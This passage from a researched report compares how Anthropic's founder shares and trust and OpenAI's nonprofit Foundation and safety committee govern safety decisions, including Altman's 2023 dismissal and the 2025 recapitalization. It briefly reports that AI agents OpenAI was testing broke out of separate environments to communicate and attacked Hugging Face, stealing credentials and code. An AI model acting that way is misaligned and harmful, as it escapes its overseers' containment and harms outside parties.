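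The founders control the Class F vote only when a majority of those still in the group agree. *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude* (Popular AI, 2026) lists the seven founders as Tom Brown, Jack Clark, Jared Kaplan, Christopher Olah, Sam McCandlish, and Dario and Daniela Amodei. Without a majority, the Class F vote generally splits in the same proportions as the Class A vote, so public shareholders would decide the outcome. The seven could tie if one of them leaves or abstains. A serious dispute among the founders over safety could therefore give investors a say on the kind of question that Class F is meant to keep from them.

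Class F ends once the group has had fewer than three of the seven founders for 90 days. Unlike most sunset clauses, this one depends on how many founders remain, not on their stake or on share transfers, and it has no time limit. If only three remained, two would be a majority and could direct 50.1% of the vote. Two of the seven, Dario and Daniela Amodei, are siblings.

### What the founders and trustees can each do

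The trust elects four directors and shareholders elect three in the general vote, so the founders choose those three as long as they agree. Before the listing, common shareholders elected two directors and preferred investors elected one, Yasmin Razavi of the venture capital firm Spark Capital. The listing therefore replaced the investors' board seat with one that the founders control.

The trust does not have complete freedom to choose or remove one of its four directors, known as the "designated" director. 凤凰网 reports that when the trust nominates this director, or removes them without alleging misconduct, the board's nominating committee can withhold approval and send the decision to an employee vote. Nasdaq normally requires independent directors on such a committee, but it exempts companies when another body controls their board. According to KSL, Anthropic has used this exemption to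 put Daniela Amodei, one of its founders, on the committee. She therefore helps decide whether the trust's decision goes to an employee vote.

This matters because the trust has a majority of only one seat. If the designated director sided with the three directors the founders elect, they would outvote the trust's other three directors.

The board would decide whether to remove the chief executive. Four trust-elected directors would normally be enough to dismiss Dario Amodei, and the founders could not reverse the decision because they control only three seats. If those directors refused to act, the trustees could replace them, but they would need the designated director's vote, and employees might have to approve a new designated director. When OpenAI's board dismissed its chief executive in 2023, nearly all the employees threatened to leave. Anthropic's staff might also side with a founder,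 and they would have a formal vote besides being able to threaten to resign.

Some board decisions may require a supermajority of directors, according to what Fried told Gioino before the listing. Under an earlier charter described by loops, matters listed in a confidential agreement needed approval from either 61% of directors or the investors' director. On a board of seven, 61% means five directors, one more than the trust elects.

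No trustee can order Anthropic to stop a model release. Popular AI points out that, under Anthropic's S-1, the trustees have no authority over day-to-day management or strategy. Bilanz's *Wer bei Anthropic vor dem Börsengang wirklich mitbestimmt* (2026), a German version of a Wall Street Journal article, nevertheless describes the trust as able to stop company decisions. The trustees can advise, and they can elect directors who would stop a release. Before the listing, the charter also entitled the trust to advance notice of a few major events, including a transfer of a sufficiently capable model.

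Stokel-Walker could not tell from the prospectus who inside the company has the final say, and Kevin Frazier, the law professor he interviewed, had not seen an explicit requirement for management to defer to the board. The board has a safety and risk committee, and both of its members at the time of the filing, Narasimhan and Liddell, held seats that the trust fills. If management wanted to release a model and that committee objected, the full board could presumably intervene, but only if it learned of the danger in time.

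Both the trust's directors and the founders would have to agree to drop PBC status, because the directors could refuse to propose the change and the founders could vote it down. Outside shareholders cannot force the trust or the founders to abandon the public benefit purpose. KSL reports that even if someone with no commitment to the mission acquired the Class T share, directors would still have to follow the charter's provisions on the company's purpose.

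### Who can now change the trust

Press reports before the listing put the failsafe at 85% of voting power. With Class F in place, Class A holders together have 49.9% of the general vote. If the failsafe counted general votes, outside investors could not reach 85%, or even a majority, without the founders.

The founders could not reach 85% alone either. Their Class A and Class F shares together give them roughly 57% of the general vote, so they would need about two-thirds of the remaining Class A votes.

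But Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, concludes from the filing that the founders can overrule the trust if the employees join them. This suggests that employee consent has replaced a supermajority vote by investors. The rules for the designated director are similar, because the founders have a member on the committee that can challenge the trust, and the employees settle the challenge. Class E's limited voting rights are also consistent with this reading.

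In practice, outside investors cannot change or abolish the trust by themselves, and the founders appear to need employees' support to do so. The trustees can also agree to changes, and in 2023 Anthropic expected most changes to happen this way.

The change removes the basis of Stein-Perlman's original worry, because investors can no longer dismiss the trustees on their own. It also removes the basis of Fried's defence, which was that the trustees would behave reasonably because investors could dismiss them. The trustees now have more to fear from the founders and staff, whose work they are supposed to oversee.

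Employees may be better judges of safety than investors, since they see the models before release and many joined because of the company's mission. But they also have reasons to resist restraint, since a long delay could reduce the value of any stock they own and they may trust the founders more than a panel of outsiders. They would probably defend the trust against a plainly selfish founder, but it is much less certain that they would defend it against a popular founder who sincerely believed the company had to move faster.

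### The founders' votes and their stake

Each founder owns about 240 million shares, according to Lichtenberg, so the seven own about 1.68 billion. At $83 a share, a company worth about $1.5 trillion has roughly 18.1 billion shares. The founders therefore own about 9.3% of Anthropic (1.68 / 18.1). Class F gives them 50.1% of the votes, so the wedge between their votes and their ownership is about 41 percentage points.

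That figure leaves out the votes on the founders' Class A shares. If the stakes of Amazon, Google and the Public Benefit Fund are all Class N, then Class A makes up at most about two-thirds of the company. The founders would own about 14% of Class A, which would add 7 points to their share of the vote and bring the full wedge to about 48 points. The table uses the simpler figure.

| Company or group of companies | Controllers' votes | Controllers' equity | Wedge | Controllers' part of a $1 billion loss |
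|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic at listing | 50.1% | 9.3% | 41 points | $93 million |
| Anthropic after the founders' pledge | 50.1% | 1.9% | 48 points | $19 million |
| Alphabet | 52.7% | 9–12% | 41–44 points | $90–120 million |
| Meta | 61% | 13.5% | 47 points | $135 million |
| SpaceX | 82.4% | 42% | 40 points | $420 million |
| Average in Masulis and colleagues, 1995–2003 | 66.8% | 39.4% | 27 points | $394 million |
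| Average in Cremers and colleagues, eight years after listing | 57% | 34% | 23 points | $340 million |

The wedge between the founders' voting power and their ownership is much wider at Anthropic than the averages in the research, but similar to those at other founder-controlled AI developers. Anthropic's founders have a smaller voting majority than the average insiders in those studies, but the wedge is wide because they own so little of the company. Each of the seven owns only 1.3%, and four of them, who together own 5.3%, can direct the Class F vote.

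The founders have each pledged to give away 80% of their Anthropic equity. This would cut their combined stake to 1.9% and widen the wedge between their voting power and their equity to about 48 points, or slightly more counting the votes on the shares they keep. Lichtenberg notes that a founder could give away as much as 98% and still have a say in the Class F vote.

Founders can sometimes keep the votes on shares they give away. *Anthropic IPO exhibits show 9% interest on Broadcom's $42bn chip notes* (Rijo, 2026) reports that Dario Amodei votes the shares of two charities. If the founders kept the votes on all the shares they gave away, their share of the vote would stay at about 57%, and the wedge between their voting power and their economic ownership would grow to about 55 percentage points.

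A smaller stake makes restraint cheaper for the founders. The safety programme in the earlier example has a net cost to the company of $40 million and prevents $200 million of harm to others. With 9.3% of the equity, the founders would bear $3.7 million of that cost, so they would approve the programme if they valued a dollar of harm to strangers at more than about two cents of their own money. After the pledge, they would bear less than $1 million, and less than half a cent would be enough. But they would also lose less than $1 million from a reckless decision that cost shareholders $40 million.

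The founders are more exposed to the share price than the percentages suggest. At $83, each founder's stake is worth about $20 billion. A 10% fall would cost each of them about $2 billion, or $400 million after the pledge. A founder who wants to fund charities may also care about the value of the shares already given away. The pledge probably weakens the personal motive for profit, but it could leave a strong charitable one, because a founder could sincerely believe that a higher share price would save more lives.

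A widening wedge is some reason to worry, because Cremers and colleagues found the late valuation discount mainly at companies where the wedge had grown. The comparison is loose, though, because the insiders in that study did not generally reduce their stakes by giving most of their wealth to charity, and none answered to a board majority chosen by a separate trust.

### How independent the trust is

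Anthropic's founder shares and its trust both limit the power of outside investors. A hostile bidder who bought every Class A share that the founders do not own could not elect a single director while the founders voted together, and could not fill the trust's seats even if the founders disagreed. This is as strong a defence against shareholder votes as anything at Meta or Alphabet. Unlike those companies, Anthropic also has a trust that prevents its founders from choosing most of the board.

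A less favourable view is that Anthropic is a founder-controlled company with an advisory trust. The founders helped choose the first trustees, and earlier trustees have chosen every later one. Frazier told Stokel-Walker that the founders' involvement could help preserve the mission but also raises questions about the trustees' independence. Anthropic has said that the trustees choose new members in consultation with the company. Under the listing terms, they decide by majority vote after notifying the board's nominating committee, on which Daniela Amodei sits. Trustees serve one-year terms, which they can renew without limit.

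People chosen by founders can still turn against them, and Anthropic's founders have no vote on who becomes a trustee. The trust's formal powers are also more than advisory, since it could replace three directors without anyone's approval and probably a fourth with the employees' support. But those powers are useful only if the trustees are willing to defy people whose judgment they have good reason to respect. Fried observed in June 2026 that the arrangement had not been tested. He also noted that neither Ilya Sutskever nor Mira Murati set up a comparable body when they started their own companies after leaving OpenAI.

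The trustees' expertise may be a bigger weakness than their legal position. Mowshowitz describes the trust as a good governance body but not an AI safety body. Of the first five trustees, only Christiano had founded an organisation to work on keeping AI systems under human control. Kingston, writing before Stubbs joined, thought the trustees might represent concerns about foreign policy and economic disruption well but concerns about loss of control over AI less well. Stein-Perlman was concerned that the trust had neither replaced its safety experts with new ones nor put any on the board.

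Trustees do not need to be AI researchers to choose good directors, but they do have to judge whether the directors are asking the right questions about unfamiliar risks. Fontaine and Stubbs know about national security, and Stubbs belongs to a group of scientists who advise the US government on it. According to Kingston, Bernanke endorsed *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a 2025 book that warns of human extinction from AI, so he evidently takes the danger seriously. If neither the trustees nor the directors have enough technical knowledge, both will depend on management's account of how dangerous a model is, and management includes the founders they are supposed to check. As at the Danish foundations, one or two well-informed people close to the company could help, if they were willing to contradict management.

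The trust will matter more when the founders are gone. Once Class F ends, Class A holders will elect the three general seats, and directors will serve staggered three-year terms, so only about a third of the board will face election each year. The trust will still choose a majority of the board, and Mowshowitz expects it to run Anthropic from then on. Its members will then have the most power over the company, and the people who designed the trust, who probably understand the technology best, will no longer have the votes to oppose them.

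## The OpenAI Foundation's control of OpenAI

OpenAI's nonprofit board has tried to overrule the company's management, which Anthropic's trustees have never publicly done. In November 2023 it dismissed the chief executive, Sam Altman, but within a week he had his job back and most of the directors who had dismissed him had left the board. The nonprofit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, still chooses the company's directors, on terms it agreed with two state attorneys general in 2025.

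### The 2019 design

OpenAI began in 2015 as a nonprofit. Its mission is to ensure that artificial general intelligence (AGI) benefits all of humanity. It defines AGI as highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work. Donations could not pay for the computing power that large models need, so in 2019 OpenAI created a for-profit subsidiary that could sell stakes to investors and reward staff.

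The nonprofit's board managed this subsidiary. Investors could not vote on who sat on the board, and caps limited what they could earn. The first investors could receive at most 100 times what they put in. Profit above the caps belonged to the nonprofit.

The subsidiary's operating agreement put the mission ahead of profit and advised investors to view their investment in the spirit of a donation. Only a minority of the nonprofit's directors could hold a financial stake in the subsidiary, and those who did could not vote when investors' interests conflicted with the mission. OpenAI also reserved AGI for the nonprofit to govern. Microsoft, its largest investor, had rights to OpenAI's technology but not to AGI. As Not For Private Gain's *Statement on OpenAI’s Restructuring* (2025) explains, this left OpenAI free not to sell AGI if that was best for humanity. Not For Private Gain is a campaign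 by lawyers and AI policy advocates who opposed OpenAI's later changes.

On paper, this structure was a stronger mission lock than Anthropic has now. One board could choose the management and had a duty to put the mission first, and no founder or investor had votes to use against it.

### The dismissal and return of Sam Altman

The board had six members in November 2023, including Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman. The other four were Ilya Sutskever, Adam D'Angelo, Helen Toner and Tasha McCauley. On 17 November they dismissed Altman, saying he had not been "consistently candid" with them, and removed Brockman as chair. Nobody had the legal power to reverse these decisions. Microsoft had committed about $13 billion to OpenAI but had no seat on the board.

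The staff could leave, however, and Microsoft could hire them. Within days, more than 700 of about 770 employees had signed a letter threatening to move to Microsoft unless the directors resigned. Microsoft had already offered jobs to Altman and Brockman, and according to the letter it had promised places for everyone else. It also supplied OpenAI's computing power and had rights to use its existing models, so the staff could have resumed much of their work there. Many of them were also due to sell shares in a deal that valued OpenAI at about $86 billion, and the deal might have collapsed if Altman stayed away.

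If the board had refused to reinstate Altman, it would have kept full legal control of a company with hardly any staff. The same people would probably have built similar models at Microsoft, where no nonprofit could stop them. Directors who cared only about the mission could reasonably have thought this worse than taking Altman back. Toner reportedly told OpenAI's executives that letting the company collapse could be consistent with its mission. That would have been true if the work had stopped or moved somewhere safer, but Microsoft's offer to hire the staff made the work unlikely to stop.

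Altman returned four days after his dismissal, following what Stokel-Walker calls an unprecedented employee revolt and huge pressure from investors. Of the four directors who had removed him, only D'Angelo kept a seat.

The new board hired the law firm WilmerHale to investigate. According to the summary that OpenAI published in March 2024, Altman's dismissal resulted from a breakdown in trust between him and the directors. The firm did not attribute it to concerns about product safety, the pace of development or the company's finances. It found that the directors had acted within their discretion, but that Altman's conduct did not require his removal. It also found that they had acted hastily, without warning important partners or giving Altman a chance to respond.

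Toner later said that Altman had given the board inaccurate information about OpenAI's safety processes on several occasions. Her account is compatible with the review, because directors who cannot trust what their chief executive tells them will struggle to supervise safety.

The crisis is imperfect evidence of what would happen if a board stopped a dangerous model. Directors who identified and explained a specific danger might keep more of the staff on their side. But the delay could reduce the value of employees' shares, and rivals would still be hiring. The board already had full legal power in 2023, so stronger legal powers alone would not have changed the result.

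### From the 2024 plan to the 2025 recapitalization

OpenAI's need for capital kept growing, and investors made some of its new funding conditional on a restructuring. In December 2024 OpenAI proposed that a new public benefit corporation (PBC) would run the business. The nonprofit would no longer control the company, but it would own a minority of the shares and fund charitable work in fields such as health care, education and science.

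Opponents appealed to the attorneys general of Delaware, where OpenAI is incorporated, and California, where it is based, who both supervise charities. Not For Private Gain's *An Open Letter* argued that OpenAI's founding documents put the charitable purpose ahead of any wish to build AGI. It quoted Brockman saying that the goal "isn't to be the ones to build it" but to make sure AGI goes well for the world. EyesOnOpenAI, a coalition of nonprofit, labour and philanthropic organisations, pressed California to protect the charity's assets.

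In February 2025 Elon Musk, a co-founder who had left OpenAI and was already suing it, led a $97.4 billion bid for the nonprofit's assets. The board rejected the bid, but it made it harder to justify giving up the nonprofit's control for a stake that press reports valued at about $30 billion.

OpenAI changed course in May 2025. In a letter to California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, OpenAI (2025) wrote that the nonprofit would keep control of the new PBC and become a significant shareholder. It said it had decided this after consulting civic leaders, Bonta, and Delaware's attorney general, Kathy Jennings. The Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025) gives the attorneys general more credit, saying the new plan followed their "engagement and prompting."

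Critics were only partly satisfied. Not For Private Gain pointed out that the old operating agreement put the mission first, while an ordinary PBC's directors would not have to. The attorneys general negotiated for another five months. OpenAI completed the recapitalization on 28 October 2025, under terms that again put the mission first, but only on safety and security. The table draws on Not For Private Gain's comparison.

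| | 2019 structure | December 2024 plan | October 2025 outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mission ranks above profit | Yes | No | On safety and security only |
| Nonprofit's control | Manages the company | None beyond a minority shareholder's votes | Appoints directors and approves safety decisions |
| Nonprofit governs AGI | Yes | No | No |
| Attorneys general can reach the company through the nonprofit | Yes | No | Yes, within the nonprofit's remaining powers |
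| Nonprofit's financial interest | About 2%, plus profit above the caps | Reportedly 9–19% | 26%, plus a right to more shares |

The old and new financial terms are hard to compare because the old arrangement was worth most to the nonprofit if OpenAI became extraordinarily profitable. In a hypothetical case where investors' caps added up to $200 billion and OpenAI eventually paid out that amount, the nonprofit would have received about $4 billion under the old terms and $52 billion with a 26% stake. If OpenAI paid out $1 trillion, the nonprofit would have received more than $800 billion under the old terms and $260 billion with the stake. Investors' gains are no longer capped, so they have more reason to favour a race towards the most extreme outcomes.

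### What the Foundation controls now

The Foundation controls the operating company, OpenAI Group PBC, through OpenAI's Class N stock. Under the California Attorney General's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025), as long as the Foundation holds this stock, it alone can appoint the company's directors, and it can also remove them. The company also needs the Foundation's written approval to:

- change its mission or its governance guidelines
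- sell itself or its material assets
- issue more Class N stock, or create most other kinds of stock that can vote on directors
- change its charter or bylaws in a way that particularly harms the Class N holder.

Other shareholders can interfere only by removing directors. Not For Private Gain found that this takes a two-thirds shareholder vote, and that the other shareholders cannot remove more than a third of the board in any twelve months. According to OpenAI's *Our structure*, the Foundation owned 26% of the company at the recapitalization, Microsoft roughly 27%, and employees and other investors the remaining 47%. If every share had one vote, removing a director against the Foundation's wishes would have taken about 90% of everyone else's shares, which would have been impossible without Microsoft. The Foundation would still have chosen the replacement.

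The Foundation exercises its other main power through its Safety and Security Committee, which oversees how OpenAI develops and deploys its models. The committee can require the company to reduce a risk, and can halt a release even if the model meets OpenAI's own safety thresholds. The memorandum also required a contract giving the committee "an effective approval right" over the company's actions on safety and security.

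This is a more direct power than Anthropic's trustees have, since they can act only through the directors.

It is less clear how the approval right works in practice. OpenAI has not published the contract or the 2024 board resolution that sets out the committee's authority. Stokel-Walker reports that under OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, its policy on dangerous capabilities, an internal group recommends safeguards, and Altman or someone he designates decides whether a model is safe enough to release. Each important release may also need the committee's approval, or the committee may only have a right to intervene, in which case a launch goes ahead unless part-time directors notice a problem in time.

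### What directors must weigh, and who can enforce it

On most questions, the company's directors have the same balancing duty as those of any PBC, but on safety and security its charter requires them to consider only the mission, not shareholders' financial interests.

The safety programme described earlier costs shareholders $40 million and prevents $200 million of harm to others. OpenAI's directors would have to ignore the $40 million when deciding whether to adopt it. Rejecting the programme because of shareholders' losses would appear to breach the charter.

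But the mission is broad enough that directors could still take some of those commercial considerations into account. They could argue that a delay would deprive humanity of useful AI, that revenue pays for safety research, or that a less careful rival would take the lead. Not For Private Gain also criticizes the rule for not explicitly covering decisions such as lobbying, where commercial interests might conflict with the mission.

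The recapitalization terms also refer to the OpenAI Charter, a statement of principles separate from the company's certificate of incorporation. The Charter commits OpenAI to stop competing with, and start helping, any safety-conscious project with compatible values that comes close to building AGI before OpenAI does. This would be a large sacrifice for a company worth hundreds of billions of dollars. The attorneys general had the company adopt the Charter as its guiding principles, but Not For Private Gain notes that the commitment is not legally binding because it is not in the certificate of incorporation.

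Enforcement is stronger than at an ordinary PBC, where only shareholders can sue over the balancing duty. Under Delaware law, the attorney general represents a nonprofit's beneficiaries, which for OpenAI means all of humanity. California's attorney general supervises charitable assets in the state. Not For Private Gain argues that these officials could, in principle, act if the Foundation kept company directors who undermined the mission, or if the safety committee allowed a dangerous release for commercial reasons. A San Francisco court would resolve disputes over the California memorandum.

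Bonta's office can also monitor the company. Foundation directors must be available to meet with the office twice a year, and senior company staff every quarter. The Foundation must give the office 21 days' notice before agreeing to a change of control, a new mission or a material loss of its Class N rights. The office can hire experts to review such a change at the Foundation's expense. But the memorandum does not require OpenAI to notify the office before releasing a model, so an attorney general who wanted to stop a dangerous launch might learn of it too late.

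These officials also have other interests to consider, as Pennsylvania's attorney general did when he blocked the sale of Hershey. The California memorandum records that OpenAI generates thousands of jobs and more than $1 billion a year in economic benefits for the state. It also contains OpenAI's promise to keep its headquarters there. An attorney general who forced the company to slow down would put some of these benefits at risk.

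### How the committee has used its authority

Zico Kolter, a Carnegie Mellon professor who works on AI safety, chairs the committee. He testified in May 2026, during the trial of Musk's lawsuit, that it had twice formally asked for a model to be delayed and had delayed others by requesting more data before its final review. According to Not For Private Gain (2026), Kolter said nobody had resisted.

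This is good evidence that the committee does more than approve what management wants, but weaker evidence that it could prevail in a serious dispute with management. The length and cost of the delays are not public, and management has little reason to resist a short delay. Kolter spoke four months before OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, so that decision was not among his examples.

A security failure that summer was a harder test. In May 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing in separate, closed environments found a way to communicate with each other. In July, about 700 of them took part in an attack on Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, stealing credentials and copying private code. On 27 June, OpenAI staff had linked suspicious activity to the tests but advised that stopping the tests "was not required". After agents crashed an internal server on 4 July, the company patched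 the server and resumed testing three days later. OpenAI took a week to realise that its own models were behind the attack on Hugging Face.

The models involved had not been released, so a veto over releases would not have prevented the attack. The committee's authority also covers how OpenAI develops models, but to use it during testing, the committee needs people who can tell it what is happening. Not For Private Gain could not establish whether anyone had told the committee about the earlier warning signs. It also found no public evidence that the Foundation had any staff to help oversee the company, although the Foundation had hired people to make grants.

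Asked whether the nonprofit employed safety researchers, Bret Taylor, who chairs both boards, testified that the company is the part of OpenAI that "ensures safety" and called the nonprofit a "grantmaking organization". The nonprofit doesn't need to duplicate the company's research. But if everyone who understands a model's dangers works for the company, the committee depends on the company's account of those dangers, a problem Anthropic's trustees share.

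In response to the attack, OpenAI slowed its training, promised new safeguards, and said the committee would oversee the investigation. That oversight makes the committee better able to judge what went wrong, but only after the harm has occurred.

### Overlapping boards

The Foundation is supposed to oversee the company, but the two boards have mostly the same members. At the recapitalization, seven of the Foundation's eight directors also sat on the company's board. Kolter was the exception, because the attorneys general required the committee's chair to serve only on the Foundation board. In July 2026, OpenAI added David Vélez and Robin Vince, who run companies that are significant OpenAI customers, to both boards.

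Nearly all of the Foundation's directors also sit on the company's board, so they are judging themselves when they consider replacing the company's directors. They also owe duties to the company's shareholders on most matters, which the single board of 2023 did not. Ellen Aprill, a specialist in nonprofit law, told Stokel-Walker that the 2025 settlement was stronger than the earlier proposals, but said of directors who serve on both boards that "it's hard not to be dazzled by the potential for profits".

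OpenAI says the overlap avoids "fragmented governance" and ensures that the mission and commercial success advance together. Directors who attend both boards' meetings know more about the company than outsiders would. The Danish evidence gives this argument some support, but only for an overlap of up to a quarter of the foundation's board.

The California memorandum requires directors who serve on both boards to take annual training on their separate duties. The company's chief compliance officer helps provide the training. OpenAI did not respond when CalMatters asked about other possible safeguards for the Foundation's independence (*OpenAI just cut a deal with California*, 2025).

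The safety committee has become more independent since its early months. When Kolter joined in August 2024, OpenAI listed Altman, its chief executive, as a member, so Altman was helping to oversee his own decisions. Altman left the committee the following month.

### Paul Christiano's appointment

The attorneys general gave OpenAI a year to add a second director who served only on the Foundation's board. In September 2026 the Foundation appointed Paul Christiano, who had been one of Anthropic's first trustees. From 2017 to 2021 he led research at OpenAI on aligning AI with human interests. He has a vote on the Foundation's board, sits on the safety committee and attends the company's board meetings as a non-voting observer.

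Christiano's appointment satisfies Delaware's condition that two Foundation directors not serve on the company's board. Under California's slightly different wording, a "current" Foundation director would serve only on the Foundation's board, and "current" could mean someone already in office in October 2025. Taking an existing director off the company's board would have reduced the overlap by one person, but adding Christiano left all the shared directors in place. If nobody else has left, nine of the Foundation's eleven directors serve on both boards.

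Christiano's public views make him hard to dismiss as a friendly appointment. In *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board* (Christiano, 2026), he wrote that the AI industry, including OpenAI, was not on track to reduce the risk of losing control of AI to an acceptable level. He put the risk of a catastrophic and irreversible loss of control at 4% over the next year and 15% over three years. He added that joining was neither an endorsement nor a criticism of OpenAI's safety practices, and that people should judge developers by behaviour and results they can verify from outside.

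Two months later, he put the risk of an AI takeover in the following year at about 10% and said of AI laboratories' work on algorithms, "I think they should stop that right now" (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI board member puts AI takeover risk next year at about 10%*). Taylor had welcomed him as someone who would strengthen the board's oversight, and the Foundation's announcement praised people "prepared to challenge prevailing assumptions".

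The appointment adds technical expertise to the committee, which critics say Anthropic's trust lacks. But Christiano cannot stop anything with his vote alone. If the committee's other members are still those OpenAI named in September 2024, he and Kolter are two of five, and the other three also sit on the company's board. Even with Kolter's support, he would need to persuade at least one of them, though he can make it embarrassing for them to refuse.

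### The Foundation's stake in OpenAI's success

Almost all of the Foundation's wealth comes from OpenAI. Slashdot's *OpenAI's Nonprofit Becomes Largest US Charity, With $167 Billion* (2026) quotes a New York Times report on the Foundation's latest tax filing. At the end of 2025, the Foundation had about $140.2 billion in OpenAI equity and rights to another $26.8 billion in shares. It had started that year with about $14 million. The $167 billion total became public only in December 2026, when the stake was almost certainly worth more. Not For Private Gain had valued the stake at close to $200 billion in September.

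This stake gives the Foundation a reason to want the company well run, but it also means the Foundation shares the cost of caution. With 26% of the equity, it would bear $10.4 million of the $40 million cost in the earlier example. It should still approve the programme unless it believed that $10.4 million of grants would do more good than preventing $200 million of harm, which would require each dollar of grants to do more than about $19 of good.

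Directors would be more tempted to avoid larger sacrifices. A delay that cut OpenAI's value by 10% would have cost the Foundation about $14 billion at the end-of-2025 valuation. By comparison, in March 2026 the Foundation planned to spend at least $1 billion over the next year. A director could sincerely believe that using the money to cure diseases would do more good than reducing an uncertain risk. The mission-only rule for safety decisions bars directors from considering shareholders' financial interests, including the Foundation's, but a director could still count charitable grants as part of the mission.

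The Foundation also holds a warrant, a right to receive more shares if OpenAI's share price rises more than tenfold over 15 years. Not For Private Gain raises the concern that this rewards speed when the public would benefit from caution. The warrant could also reward risk. Suppose one strategy was certain to multiply the share price by eight, while another had a 40% chance of multiplying it by fifteen and otherwise made the shares worthless. The first strategy would be better for ordinary shareholders, returning eight times their money compared with an average of six for the second. But the warrant would pay only if the Foundation chose the second and it succeeded. The old right to profits above the caps had a similar effect, so this incentive predates 2025.

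The Foundation could remove much of this conflict by selling its shares. Its control comes from the Class N stock, which is separate from its 26% stake. Bracy (2026), in *We got California to intervene about OpenAI's corporate switch from nonprofit status*, written with Orson Aguilar for EyesOnOpenAI, notes that the Foundation could sell that stake at any time and still control the board. It would then resemble Anthropic's trust, with power over the company and little financial interest in it. But it would also lose the votes that help it block the removal of directors. Other shareholders could then remove directors with two-thirds of their votes, instead of the roughly 90% they need now.

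### Musk's lawsuit and OpenAI's plans to list

Musk contributed $38 million to OpenAI in its early years and later accused Altman and Brockman of turning a charity into a moneymaking business behind his back. A jury in Oakland, California, rejected his case in May 2026 after deliberating for about two hours. OPB's *Jury sides with OpenAI in court battle with Elon Musk* (2026) reports that the jury was advisory and that Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers accepted its verdict the same day.

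The jury found that Musk had sued too late, which disposed of his claims for breach of charitable trust and unjust enrichment, according to Law360's *OpenAI Beats Musk Suit Over For-Profit Restructuring*. The jurors therefore did not need to decide whether Microsoft had helped with any breach, or whether Musk had hurt his own case by hiring OpenAI staff for a rival business. The judge said that substantial evidence supported the finding and that she had been "prepared to dismiss on the spot" (Fortune, 2026). Musk vowed to appeal, according to PBS.

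The verdict did not settle whether OpenAI had betrayed its founding purpose. Unless an appeal revives the case, the attorneys general are best placed to raise that question in court. Bracy and Aguilar wrote in July 2026 that California's attorney general had confirmed, in response to a public records request, that his office was investigating OpenAI. The existence of an investigation does not establish that OpenAI broke the memorandum.

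On the day of the recapitalization, Altman said a stock market listing was OpenAI's "most likely path" because of its capital needs (The Philadelphia Inquirer, 2025). In June 2026 OpenAI confidentially submitted draft listing documents, but it had not decided when to list (Wehner, 2026). By September, press reports suggested a listing in 2027 or sooner.

EyesOnOpenAI has asked the Securities and Exchange Commission to pause the listing or attach conditions until OpenAI fully discloses its governance risks. It argues that investors may not realise that a charity bound to put its mission above the share price can choose the board. It assumes that the Foundation might use this power against the company, whereas other critics fear that it never will.

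A listing would not by itself end the Foundation's control, since the memorandum preserves it for as long as the Foundation holds the Class N stock. The Foundation could agree to weaken its own rights to make the shares easier to sell, but it would have to notify California's attorney general first. Not For Private Gain calls for OpenAI to confirm publicly that both the Class N powers and the safety committee's contractual rights will survive. Once the company is listed, shareholders with $2 million of stock could sue over how directors balance profit and mission. If they sued over a safety decision, the directors could answer that the charter forbids them to consider those shareholders' losses.

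## Pressures that remain, and decisions in which safety cost revenue

Investors cannot outvote the OpenAI Foundation or Anthropic's founders, but they can decline to fund the next data centre. Suppliers, staff and customers can also withhold what a frontier AI developer needs.

### New money

In October 2024 OpenAI raised $6.6 billion. According to press reports at the time, investors could ask for their money back if it did not restructure within two years. In March 2025 the Japanese investment group SoftBank agreed to lead a $40 billion funding round, but the total could fall to $20 billion if OpenAI did not finish restructuring by the end of the year. The *AI Safety Index* (2026), a set of safety grades from the nonprofit Future of Life Institute, reports that OpenAI's leaders described the restructuring as necessary to secure more investment.

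These investors could not choose the nonprofit's directors, but missing the 2025 deadline for recapitalization could have cost OpenAI $20 billion. OpenAI completed the recapitalization two months early.

OpenAI's December 2024 plan would have ended the nonprofit's control. The final terms kept that control, and SoftBank still went ahead. Investors got ordinary shares with no cap on their profits, and they seem to have cared more about what they could earn than about who appointed the directors.

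Anthropic's PBC status could also make raising money more expensive. Axios' *Anthropic IPO storylines to watch* (2026) suggested that this status might lead some investors to discount the stock. If its shares sold for 10% less, Anthropic would have to issue about 11% more of them to raise the same amount. Morningstar's *Anthropic’s IPO will be huge—and risky* advised investors to watch whether stronger safeguards could slow releases or limit what Anthropic earns from its best models. The size of Anthropic's offering suggests that few investors have been put off so far.

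### Fixed obligations

During a delay, a developer loses revenue but still owes what it has committed to pay for computing power. Fortune reported in November 2026 that Anthropic had disclosed about $895 billion of future spending commitments, mostly for computing and infrastructure. *Founder control, Trump risk, giant losses* (Hoffman, Gold and Goswami, 2026) puts Anthropic's future leases for computing and infrastructure at $417 billion.

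Anthropic's third-quarter revenue was about $17 billion, or $68 billion at an annual rate. As an illustration, its commitments would come to about $90 billion a year if spread evenly over ten years. Anthropic can therefore meet them only if it keeps growing or raising money. It made an operating loss of $567 million in the third quarter, which it blamed mainly on expensive short-term computing contracts.

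Anthropic also has large financial reserves. Mowshowitz calculates that it had $131 billion on hand before the listing, which raised nearly $120 billion more. It could survive losing a quarter's revenue. A pause of several years would be much harder to afford, unless its suppliers agreed to change their contracts.

### Suppliers and staff

Google, Microsoft and Nvidia all own non-voting Class N stock in Anthropic and supply the company with chips or computing power. A long pause could reduce their sales to Anthropic and the value of their shares in it. They could respond by charging Anthropic more or giving other customers priority when chips are scarce.

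These investments can come with large purchase commitments. In November 2025 Microsoft agreed to invest up to $5 billion in Anthropic and Nvidia up to $10 billion, while Anthropic committed to buy $30 billion of computing from Microsoft. There is no public evidence that a supplier has used such a deal to speed up a release. Google's interests are also mixed, because its Gemini models compete with Anthropic's and could gain customers if Anthropic paused.

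An engineer with $5 million of company stock would lose $500,000 if a delay cut the share price by 10%, and a rival might offer the engineer a new pay package. OpenAI's staff brought back Sam Altman in November 2023 by threatening to leave. A stock market listing could weaken this pressure from employees over time by letting them sell their shares and invest elsewhere.

### Rivals

Customers can quickly switch to another developer's model. Anthropic's revenue grew by about 45% in the third quarter of 2026, after growing by about 144% in the second. Mowshowitz attributes part of the slowdown to a period when Anthropic's models compared less well with those of OpenAI and other developers. Growth of 45% in three months is still very fast, but the slowdown happened without any deliberate pause.

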